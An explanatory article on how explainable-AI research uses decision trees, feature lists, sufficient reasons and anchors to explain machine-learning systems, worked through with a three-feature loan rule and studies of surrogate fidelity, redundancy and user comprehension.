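# Decision trees, feature lists, bar charts, proof paths and and-or graphs as explanations of AI systems

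## What an explanation of an AI system has to do

An explanation of an AI system is information that helps a person understand why the system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Explanations are needed mostly for machine learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. A neural network that decides on loans may hold millions of numerical settings, and a loan officer who read them all would still not know why it rejected an applicant. Research on this problem is called explainable AI (XAI), and it has produced explanations in many forms, including diagrams, charts, logical derivations and plain sentences.

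*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, lists the formalisms that researchers had proposed as explanations. They include decision trees, which are flow charts of questions that end in a decision, and feature lists, where a feature is a piece of input information that a system uses, such as income. They also include bar charts, often with one bar per feature to show how much it counted, and proof paths, which are the chains of rules and facts by which a system derived a conclusion. And-or graphs are also on the list. These are diagrams that break a result into parts that are all needed and alternatives of which one is enough.

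They also warned that a description of a system's architecture can satisfy a computer scientist that the system is sound, and that people may then mistake it for a genuine explanation, although it doesn't help a user form a good mental model. They use "mental model" to mean the knowledge that lets a person interpret a system, predict what it will do, simulate it mentally and recognise where it stops working. Their example is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It is formally very simple, but with hundreds of factors and weights it explains almost nothing to a human reader. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

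For this reason Mueller and colleagues speak of candidate explanations. They hold that no text or diagram is an explanation in itself. Whether it becomes one depends on the material, the situation, the person's goals and what the person already knows and believes, so a decision tree might explain a loan system to its programmer but not to the applicant. A problem with this view is that something false could qualify if it had a good effect. Mueller and colleagues come close to accepting this when they note that a user may prefer a simple and perhaps misleading explanation that helps to avoid error. Anyone judging an explanation therefore has to check both whether it is useful to the person and whether it is true of the system.

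Mueller and colleagues also distinguish explanation from justification, though they admit that the distinction is not always clear. In one passage, a formal statement of why the builders made the system as they did counts as a justification rather than an explanation. In another, a justification is an argument for a particular decision, of the kind that researchers added to early expert systems (programs that reasoned from hand-written rules) after simply restating the rules had proved inadequate. It is still useful to distinguish an argument that a decision was reasonable from an account of how the system reached it. "People with high debt often default" may be a good argument for refusing a loan, but it doesn't show whether the system used debt in its decision.

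### Format and reference

Mueller and colleagues also separate the format of an explanation, which is how it is expressed, from its reference, which is what it is about. Their formats include heat maps and other visualisations, text, logical expressions, process diagrams, networks, tables, timelines and trees, and one explanation may mix several of them. Their references include examples, patterns, features and their weights, decisions and goals, algorithms and proofs, incidents, and causal relations. The two lists are independent, so a table may hold examples or weights.

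The names of the five forms mix formats and references. "Bar chart" and "decision tree" name formats. "Proof path" names a reference, since a proof can appear as a paragraph or a drawing, and "feature list" names a bit of both. This matters when comparing them. If people do better with a tree than with a bar chart, the reason may be the format, or only that this tree held more information than this chart. A fair comparison keeps the reference fixed, say one decision by one system, and changes the format.

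### What the DARPA teams built

The review came out of DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Clancey recounts in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that four of the review's five authors made up the subgroup whose job was to bring psychological models of explanation to the AI researchers. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the goal as AI systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems. Some modified neural networks to learn more recognisable features or generate explanations ("deep explanation"). Some used models with a readable structure from the start ("interpretable models"). Others experimented on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of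 it ("model induction").

The teams used several of these forms. The team at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined and-or graphs with neural networks to represent scenes and robot tasks. Gunning's (2017) programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds predicate calculus, a standard notation for logical statements, to this combination. The University of Texas at Dallas worked with a family of logical models that includes decision trees, and gave users probabilistic decision diagrams. Texas A&M trained small models to mimic deep networks and displayed the predictive features in heat maps and clusters. Raytheon BBN planned to present four modes of explanation side by side: statements, visualisations, cases, and rejections of the alternative answers. It also planned an audit trail through the network, which is rather like a proof path but with strong activations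 as links instead of rules. Rutgers explained decisions by picking out training examples.

Both documents contain a chart on which the most accurate techniques are the least explainable, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha label the chart notional, and it plots an assumption rather than measurements. They write that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness lies in how it helps people, which has to be tested in experiments. Their design compared a system with explanations, the same system with partial explanations or none, and a baseline system that could not produce explanations. The programme's user studies eventually drew 12,700 participants, according to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021).

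### A field without an agreed definition

The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine learning researchers have invented explanation methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined an explainability objective and 11% included a user study. The researchers also answered 25 of these paper-specific questions by hand and agreed with the model on 88%. This is a small sample, and the percentages reflect what the papers claim rather than whether the claims hold up, but errors at that rate would not account for the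 gap between 77% and 11%.

They say that explanation lacks a definition, both in general and for particular kinds. Explanations by features have no agreed formal standard. Even a single method can have settings with no stated meaning. LIME, a popular technique, explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour on nearby inputs. The user has to choose how close an input must be to count as nearby, but the method does not specify which aspect of the explanation that choice controls.

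Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The most popular class was feature attribution, which scores each feature by its influence on the output. Respondents mentioned it 24 times, covering 16 different techniques. 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not tested whether their explanations were true of the model or had assumed that they were. Yet about three quarters found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier studies were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

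Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a field in which researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name. There is less agreement on the remedy. Another position paper, *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026), holds that only causal assumptions can make the field coherent. A different objection is that foundations can wait, because working methods came before theory in deep learning too. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, whereas explainability has none. This reply is strong against methods that nobody tests on a task, but weaker where a method already has a precise aim. Their own example is a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the input that would alter the output, and anyone can check whether a proposed change does so.

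Researchers should state what they are explaining, and to whom, clearly enough that a test could prove them wrong. For a form of explanation, this means asking what information it contains, what people take from it, and whether it is true of the system. An explanation can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a tree with a thousand branches may contain everything about a system while its readers learn nothing from it, and a tidy chart can teach people something false.

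### One rule and three applicants

The questions are easiest to answer for a system that is small enough to know completely. Suppose a bank's program decides on loans by this rule:

approve if low debt AND (steady income OR guarantor)

A guarantor is someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. An applicant with both an income and a guarantor also satisfies the part in brackets. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of applicant, and the program approves three of them.

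| Low debt | Steady income | Guarantor | Decision | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approved | A |
| yes | yes | no | approved | |
| yes | no | yes | approved | B |
| yes | no | no | refused | |
| no | yes | yes | refused | |
| no | yes | no | refused | |
| no | no | yes | refused | |
| no | no | no | refused | C |

Applicant A has more than the rule requires, B has exactly enough, and C falls short of every requirement. Real credit systems use many more features, so the example cannot show whether a form of explanation stays readable at their scale. Its advantage over them is that anyone can look up the right answer to any question about what the program would do.

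### Single decisions, whole systems and imitations

A local explanation covers one decision, such as the approval of B, while a global explanation covers the system's behaviour over all inputs, here all eight rows. Mueller and colleagues observe that people learning a system tend to want to know how it works, while people using it want to know why it acted as it did in the current case.

Someone who has seen only the decisions on A, B and C knows three of the table's eight rows and has to guess the other five. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 different rules that fit what they have seen, including "approve anyone with low debt" and "approve anyone with a guarantor".

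A person can follow the rule that the loan program runs. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer glass-box models, whose logic is explicit by design and simple enough for a human to handle, wherever they are feasible. Nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so researchers explain those systems after the fact. One way to explain a complex system is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, and show people the surrogate instead. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the system.

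An analyst who cannot see the loan rule might fit a surrogate, "approve anyone with low debt", to the program's decisions. It matches the program on seven rows of eight, a fidelity of 87.5%, and is wrong only for an applicant with low debt and neither income nor guarantor. "Approve anyone with a guarantor" matches on five rows, or 62.5%. On a sample made up entirely of people like A, B and C, both would score 100%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases it was measured on. Even a surrogate that scores 87.5% on all eight rows can leave out two of the three features that the program uses.

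### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output or how it behaves. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a loan applicant who is told that the bank refused the loan because they had no guarantor will probably believe it. If the program actually refused for a different reason, the applicant may find a guarantor, and the program will refuse again.

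In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate the different things they want from an interpretation and to concentrate on faithfulness. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since perhaps no method can meet a strict yes-or-no standard. The low-debt surrogate is a good example of why degrees are useful. It misdescribes the program, but it is much closer to the truth than the guarantor surrogate.

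The definition of faithfulness covers both a system's behaviour and the steps that produce it, and an explanation can be right about the behaviour but wrong about the steps. One program might check debt first and then look for an income or a guarantor, while another might store the eight-row table and look up the answer. Both make the same decisions, but an accurate description of one program's steps would be false of the other. An outsider can test a claim about behaviour by entering applicants' details, but testing a claim about the steps requires some access to the program's internals.

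*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. One proxy is to scramble the model's learned weights and run the explanation method again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the lesson from earlier experiments that if the explanations stay the same, the method fails to explain anything about the model. Other tests alter the input and watch the output, or retrain the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass some of these tests and fail others, which leaves researchers disputing whether it is faithful at all. They add that faithfulness is usually necessary but not sufficient. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant that a younger applicant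 would have got the loan may be accurate but useless to them.

### Predicting the system

A researcher can find out what people take from an explanation by asking them to predict what the system will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the system's output, even where that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an explanation, an input and the output, and says what would have to change in the input for the output to be different. For C, the correct answer is that the debt must come down and C must also gain an income or a guarantor.

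Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the counterfactual test differently, presenting an altered input and asking what the model would do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the test the same way. This version is easier to score, but the answers are also easier to guess. "If C finds a guarantor, will C be approved or refused?" has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

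Guessing is also a problem in forward simulation. A person who knew nothing about the loan program and predicted "refused" every time would be right on five rows of eight, so a score of 62.5% would be no evidence of understanding. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of people who predicted without the explanation. Memory can also inflate scores. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases to explain the model and to test people on it.

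*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses prediction to test faithfulness. It argues that an observer who has a faithful explanation should predict the system's answers on related inputs better than an observer who does not. This ties the truth of an explanation to what people can do with it, which researchers can measure. But an explanation can allow good predictions without being faithful. An observer who learned only the low-debt surrogate would predict seven of the eight loan decisions correctly and know nothing of incomes or guarantors. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, since an observer who cannot read logical notation would gain nothing from a fully correct proof.

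## Decision trees

Each question in a decision tree is a node, and the first question is the root. Each possible answer has a branch that leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a decision. When a feature is a number, the question usually compares it with a threshold, such as "is income above 30,000?". To find the decision on an applicant, a reader starts at the root and follows the branches that match the applicant until reaching a leaf. The answers along the way form a path, which is a local explanation of that decision. The whole tree is a global explanation, since it covers every possible applicant.

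Sometimes the AI system is itself a decision tree, and the explanation is a drawing of that tree. In other cases a neural network makes the decisions, and the tree is a surrogate fitted to imitate it. The two drawings can look exactly alike. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) call an explanation introspective if its information comes from the process that made the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from an outside observer of that process. They warn that users may be unable to tell which they are looking at. They consider a plausible rationalisation good enough when a service robot has surprised its owner, but not when someone is investigating a fault or checking whether a system obeys the law.

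### Two trees for one rule

There is more than one way to write the loan rule as a tree. In this version the income question comes first:

```
Steady income?
├── yes: Low debt?
│        ├── yes: APPROVE
│        └── no:  REFUSE
└── no:  Guarantor?
         ├── yes: Low debt?
         │        ├── yes: APPROVE
         │        └── no:  REFUSE
         └── no:  REFUSE
```

This tree has five leaves, and the debt question appears twice, because debt matters both for people with an income and for people with only a guarantor. Moving the debt question to the top gives a smaller tree with four leaves:

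```
Low debt?
├── yes: Steady income?
│        ├── yes: APPROVE
│        └── no:  Guarantor?
│                 ├── yes: APPROVE
│                 └── no:  REFUSE
└── no:  REFUSE
```

Both trees give the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so no test of the program's outputs could favour one over the other. But they give different reasons for refusing C, who has high debt, no steady income and no guarantor. C's path is "no steady income, no guarantor, refused" in the income-first tree, which leaves out debt, and "high debt, refused" in the debt-first tree, which leaves out income and guarantors. Each reason is correct in the sense that it guarantees a refusal. But if C finds a guarantor because of the first reason, or pays off the debt because of the second, the program will refuse C again.

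If the bank's program runs one of these trees, only that tree is faithful to its steps. If it runs neither, nothing about the program makes one tree more correct than the other, so whoever chooses the tree also chooses the reason that C receives.

### Redundant conditions

B has low debt and a guarantor but no steady income. In the income-first tree, B's path is "no steady income, guarantor, low debt, approved". The program would also have approved B with a steady income, so the missing income was not part of the reason for the approval. It is on the path only because the income question came before the guarantor question. A reader could easily conclude from the path that the missing income counted in B's favour, or at least that it was part of the reason.

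The debt-first tree has the same problem, because B's path there is "low debt, no steady income, guarantor, approved". It also has a redundant condition in the path "low debt, no steady income, no guarantor, refused", because the low debt contributed nothing to the refusal.

Rearranging the questions can't fix this. The program approves some people with low debt and refuses others, so any correct tree must ask them about income or a guarantor. If it asks about income first, "no steady income" ends up on B's path. If it asks about the guarantor first, "no guarantor" ends up on the path of someone approved for having low debt and an income. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose a rule approves anyone who meets at least one of *m* conditions. Then every tree that gets all cases right has a path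 with *m* conditions for a person whose approval needed only one. With 20 conditions, that path lists 19 that the person failed before the one they met.

Izza and colleagues also give a way to remove the redundant conditions. A program drops each condition in turn and searches the tree for a path to a different decision that fits the remaining conditions. If it finds one, it puts the condition back, and otherwise it leaves the condition out. For B, dropping "no steady income" opens no path to a refusal, but dropping "guarantor" or "low debt" does. The remaining conditions, "low debt" and "guarantor", form a sufficient reason. This is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. The computation took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees from one learning program and 0.29 seconds for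 trees from another.

Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, all of which have at least one redundant path. They also trained trees on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant with one learning program and 46.9% with the other. In published examples from two programs that optimise trees to be small and accurate, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One path in these trees tests five features although two of them determine the outcome, so 60% of the path is redundant. Redundancy can be much greater in large trees. In a tree for diagnosing thyroid disease, one path has 40 steps, although the values of five or six features are enough to determine its outcome.

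They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving succinct explanations. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, goes further and lists the "intrinsic interpretability" of such models among the myths of the field. The conclusion depends heavily on that definition. If the bank's program runs the income-first tree, it did check B's income, so the full path is a faithful record of its steps. Someone who wants to predict the program's decisions can also follow the tree, even with its redundant conditions. Those conditions become a problem when a person reads a path as a list of reasons. Since trimming a path takes a fraction of a second, these results seem to support trimming paths more than giving up on trees.

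### Fitting a tree to a neural network

The best-known early method for extracting a tree from a neural network is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced in 1996. TREPAN needs no access to the network's internals. It only has to be able to run the network on inputs of its choice, and it builds the tree as follows:

1. TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and records the outputs. These replace the true answers, because the aim is to imitate the network, mistakes included.
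2. It starts with a single leaf and repeatedly picks a leaf to split. The score for each leaf is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity covers only those cases. The score is therefore the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong at that leaf.
3. If few examples reach the chosen leaf, TREPAN invents more. It draws a random value for each feature, keeps to the answers already on the path, and runs the network on the result. In the experiments it used at least 1,000 cases for every split.
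4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's outputs, and then tries to extend it into a question of the form "are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?".
5. It stops splitting a branch once it is confident that nearly all cases there get the same output. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

The questions in step 4 can remove some redundancy. With the question "at least one of steady income and guarantor?", B's path becomes "low debt, at least one of the two, approved", which no longer mentions the missing income. A drawback of step 3 is that TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can invent people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and then fit part of the tree to the network's decisions about them.

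Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, identifying the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, and two that involved recognising regions in DNA. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of new cases. They were also more accurate than trees that an ordinary learning program had built directly from the data. On heart disease, for example, the network was right on 84.5% of cases, the TREPAN tree on 81.8% and the ordinary tree on 71.0%. The evidence that people could understand the trees was weaker, because Craven and Shavlik counted the questions in each tree and the conditions in those questions but did not ask anyone to read the trees.

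Programmers now usually use a simpler method. They run the network on a dataset and then train an ordinary tree on the network's outputs. *ReasonX* (2026) includes an example in a few lines of code, with a tree at most three questions deep. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried different depths and kept the tree that matched the network most closely. For random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares fitting a new tree to the forest's predictions with choosing one representative tree from the forest.

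Some researchers no longer show the tree to the user. *HiBRIDGE* (2026), which is about robots that talk to groups of people, describes fitting surrogate trees to the model that selects the robot's behaviour. The language model GPT-5.4 then turns the relevant paths into plain sentences. These sentences are probably easier to read than a tree, but they can be wrong if the surrogate is a poor approximation of the model or if GPT-5.4 misstates the paths.

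### What a fidelity score can hide

Suppose a bank's neural network follows the loan rule but also refuses everyone who lives in a certain postcode. Out of 1,000 applicants, 50 live there, and 30 of these 50 satisfy the loan rule. An analyst fits a surrogate and gets the debt-first tree, which has no question about postcodes. The tree agrees with the network on all 950 applicants from elsewhere and on the 20 residents whom the loan rule would refuse anyway. Its fidelity is therefore 970 out of 1,000, or 97%, which is higher than any of TREPAN's scores.

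Among people from the postcode, however, the tree agrees with the network in only 20 of 50 cases (40%). A regulator who reads the tree will see a sensible lending rule and no sign of the objectionable postcode rule, which they would most want to know about. The 97% figure is accurate, but it weights every applicant equally, and the postcode rule affects few of them.

Methods for fitting trees tend to produce this result because they choose the questions that fix the most mistakes. In TREPAN's scoring, the 30 wrong cases are worth at most 0.03, so it will split any leaf with more mistakes first and may reach its size limit before it splits on the postcode. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it also stopped splitting a branch once there was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases there got the same output. A small group with its own rule can easily fall within the remaining 5% and be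 missed.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly warns that a global surrogate may smooth away regions where a system behaves differently, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. In the loan case, an analyst could report fidelity separately for each postcode, which would reveal the 40%. But the analyst must think to check postcodes, and a real dataset may contain hundreds of features and many more combinations of them.

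A tree that matched the system on every possible input would describe its behaviour completely. This is possible in principle for random forests and similar collections of trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports a result by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that an algorithm can compile such a collection into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. But that tree may still be far too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree exactly matches a given collection is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly in every case.

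### Slanted boundaries

Some simple rules need very large trees. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so on a plot of income against debt payments, each question draws a horizontal or vertical line. Suppose a system approves everyone whose income is higher than their debt payments. This rule is a diagonal line on the plot, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase.

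The number of steps the staircase needs depends on the fidelity required. Suppose that incomes and debt payments both run from 0 to 100,000 and that applicants are spread evenly over all the combinations. A tree that divides incomes into *k* equal bands, with one debt threshold in the middle of each, has 2*k* leaves and is wrong for 1/(4*k*) of applicants. One band gives two leaves and a fidelity of 75%. Reaching 95% takes five bands and 10 leaves, and reaching 99% takes 25 bands and 50 leaves. A reader of the 50-leaf tree would see dozens of unrelated-looking thresholds and might never realise that the rule was "income must exceed debt payments".

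A tree can also be trained to imitate a neural network only near a given input, where the decision boundary should be simpler than it is as a whole. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fit of such trees levelled off or fell once the networks had more than two or three layers. The paper attributes this to the trees' horizontal and vertical splits, which cannot follow smooth or curved boundaries. The linear models that LIME normally uses also fit less well as the networks grew, so the problem is not peculiar to trees.

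### Small changes in the data

Learning programs usually build a tree from the top down, choosing the question that best separates the cases at each node. When two questions are almost equally good, a few cases can determine which one the program chooses, and that choice may change everything below the node.

For example, the bank might have made 100 decisions under the loan rule. It approved 54 people with low debt, of whom 50 had an income and 4 had only a guarantor. It refused 10 people with low debt who had neither, 5 people with high debt and an income, and 31 people with high debt and no income. Approving everyone with low debt and refusing everyone else would contradict 10 of these decisions. Approving everyone with an income and refusing everyone else would contradict 9, so income is the better question for the root.

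If we replace 2 of the 10 refused low-debt applicants with 2 more people who have high debt and no income, the debt question alone is wrong for only 8 people, while the income question is still wrong for 9, so the debt question moves to the root. In both samples, the two questions rank the same by these error counts as by Gini impurity, the measure of mixed outcomes that the widely used learning program CART tries to reduce. Replacing 2 of the 100 applicants is enough to change the tree, and possibly the reason that C receives, even though the bank's rule and C's application stayed the same.

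The problem gets worse towards the bottom of a tree. Craven and Shavlik point out that ordinary learning programs have fewer examples left at each level down, so they often choose the lowest questions badly. The builder of a surrogate can avoid this shortage by running the network on as many new inputs as needed. This makes accidental reversals less likely, but two questions can still be nearly tied however many cases there are.

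### Using the tree as the system

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using surrogates for important decisions. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while one that does not match is wrong about some people, and its readers cannot tell which. Rudin advised training a readable model, such as a small tree, and letting it make the decisions. She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful features such as income and debt.

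This argument is convincing in the postcode case. If the bank's system were a tree, it could not refuse people for their postcode unless the tree contained a question about postcodes, and the regulator could read that question. The bank might still include a question about another feature that picks out the same people, but the regulator could read that question too.

The loss in accuracy is harder to judge. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, the networks were more accurate than the ordinary trees on all four problems, by 3.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The gap between the networks and the TREPAN trees was smaller, at 1.4 to 3.0 points. These are old results on small datasets, but they suggest a compromise. A bank could fit a tree to a network, then discard the network and use the tree to make decisions. The tree's fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, because the bank would not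 be using the network.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a partial version of this, in which a language model acts as a supervisor and a tree gradually takes over its decisions. The tree may apply a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. If the language model keeps contradicting a path, the cases on that path go back to the language model. The path is a faithful account of each decision the tree makes, but the remaining decisions, presumably the less routine ones, are as opaque as before.

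Rudin's advice is also hard to follow for text and images, where there is no short list of meaningful features to ask about. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) extended trees to text by making each node a question in ordinary language. On their text benchmarks, these trees matched or outperformed methods that simply prompt a language model for the answer. A reader can follow the path from question to question. But if a language model decides whether a document is, say, "hostile in tone", the tree doesn't show how the model decided, so some of the opacity remains inside the nodes.

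Using a decision tree as the system itself does not shorten the tree or remove its redundant conditions. A tree with 50 leaves is a faithful explanation if the program runs it, but most applicants would learn little from it.

### What people without technical training take from a tree

In an early experiment, reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve using decision tables, decision trees or written rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the decision for each, much like the table of eight loan applicants. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and found them easiest to use.

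Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared a tree with text and code as explanations of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. They recruited 231 people online, only 46 of whom reported any experience of computer science. The car's policy, its rule for choosing actions, was a tree three questions deep, so the explanations described the system itself and not a surrogate. Tambwekar and Gombolay wanted this because of Rudin's objection.

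Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a modified text with simpler wording and indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same information, so differences in the results should come from the format. Participants watched four short clips of the car and predicted its next actions from five options. They then made the same four predictions again with the explanation in front of them. Seeing the clips twice may have improved their predictions, but any such effect would be the same for all four groups.

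People who had the tree made the best predictions. They got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the modified text and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text, after adjustment for how well they had done without an explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay also compared each person's predictions before and after the explanation, using a score from −8 to 8 that rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. Compared with people who had the modified text, those with the tree scored 2.5 points higher and those with the program scored 1.4 points higher.

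Participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree or the program, although the tree and the program had improved performance more. They rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program. The format made no significant difference to how much they trusted the car. One participant who had the tree said it helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision.

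The tree's advantage over the modified text was smaller for people with less experience of computer science. Some groups of lay readers may therefore gain little from a tree, or do better with text, even though the tree was better on average. The tree also had at most eight leaves, so the experiment does not show that people could use one with 50. The experiment also did not compare trees with feature weights, which contain different information.

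Chen and colleagues found some further evidence that people prefer trees to code. Pilot users of their tool for reading and editing an AI system's rules found a flow chart more intuitive than programming syntax. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of users, so this is little more than an anecdote, but it agrees with the low ratings that Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants gave to the program.

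In their preliminary study, 14 university students built their own decision rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease, with a more accurate rule available as a guide. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even if those rules were somewhat less accurate. In the main study, with 43 participants, people who could edit the tree understood the AI system better than people who could only read it.

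## Feature lists

Removing the redundant condition from B's path through the decision tree leaves a list of two features, low debt and a guarantor. Such a list fits on one line and seems to need no instructions. But lists with very different meanings can look identical. Suppose A, who has low debt, an income and a guarantor, receives the list "low debt, steady income". It could be any of these:

- A ranked list names the features that mattered most, in order. A could conclude that debt mattered more than income, but not that the two were enough for approval.
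- A sufficient reason guarantees the decision. A could conclude that the program would have approved the loan even without the guarantor.
- A list of internal features names what an analyst found inside a neural network while it processed A's application. A could conclude that the network registered the low debt and the income, but not that it used either of them.

### Sufficient reasons

Marques-Silva gives the exact definition of a sufficient reason. Let f be the system, v the applicant, and vᵢ the applicant's value for feature i. A set S of features is sufficient if:

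for every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A sufficient set of features S is a sufficient reason if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Testing the features one at a time is enough because adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. If a smaller part of S were sufficient, S would still be sufficient after we removed any one feature outside that part.

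A has two sufficient reasons, {low debt, income} and {low debt, guarantor}. Each pair guarantees approval, and no single feature does, because the program refuses applicants with low debt who have neither an income nor a guarantor, and applicants with high debt even if they have both. The pair {income, guarantor} fails for the same reason. All three features together also guarantee approval, but they are not a third sufficient reason because either the income or the guarantor could be dropped.

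C's paths in the two decision trees, {high debt} and {no income, no guarantor}, are C's sufficient reasons, since each guarantees a refusal. The second needs both features because the program approved B without an income, and an income can replace a guarantor.

Either reason alone guarantees a refusal, so to get a different decision C has to change at least one feature in each. For {high debt}, that means lowering the debt, and for {no income, no guarantor}, it means gaining an income or a guarantor. Marques-Silva calls a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision a contrastive explanation, and describes a proof that these are always the minimal sets containing at least one feature from every sufficient reason. C's contrastive explanations are {debt, income} and {debt, guarantor}.

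This only works if C receives both reasons. {high debt} is correct, but on its own it can mislead C in the same way as the path in the debt-first tree.

Copying a reason straight from a program's code is also risky. The loan program might contain an ordered list of rules: refuse if debt is high; otherwise approve if there is a steady income; otherwise approve if there is a guarantor; otherwise refuse. The rule that approves A checks only income, but income is not sufficient, because the rule applies only to people who have passed the debt check. Marques-Silva gives an example in which the rule that fires omits a feature needed for the sufficient reason and includes an irrelevant one.

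### What a ranked list leaves out

Suppose C instead receives the ranked list "debt, income, guarantor". Every feature on it counted against C, and debt reasonably comes first, since high debt alone guarantees a refusal. But C can't tell from the list whether lowering the debt would be enough to avoid a refusal.

The same list would suit a bank that required at least one of the three conditions, and also a bank that required all three. C could get approved at the first bank just by paying off the debt, but would also need an income and a guarantor at the second. The bank in the example requires low debt and one of the other two conditions, so if C only pays off the debt, the bank will refuse C again. The list doesn't show how the rule combines the conditions with "and" and "or", and reordering the three names wouldn't change that.

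### Anchors

Checking a sufficient reason means ruling out every possible exception, which can be difficult for a complex system. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, settles for conditions that nearly always lead to the same decision. It needs only to run the system and observe its outputs. It measures a candidate condition in two ways:

- Precision is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the same output as the case being explained.
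- Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the condition.

Anchors builds sets of conditions one feature at a time. At each step it runs the system on sampled cases to estimate the precision of each candidate set, and takes more samples when the best candidates have similar estimates. It selects the set with the highest coverage among those whose precision is very likely above a chosen threshold, often 95%.

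If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, these are the figures for C's refusal:

| Condition | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 100% | 50% |
| No income | 75% | 50% |
| No guarantor | 75% | 50% |
| No income and no guarantor | 100% | 25% |

The two conditions with 100% precision are C's sufficient reasons. Anchors would choose "high debt" because it covers more people. C would then receive only one reason and face the same risk of a second refusal.

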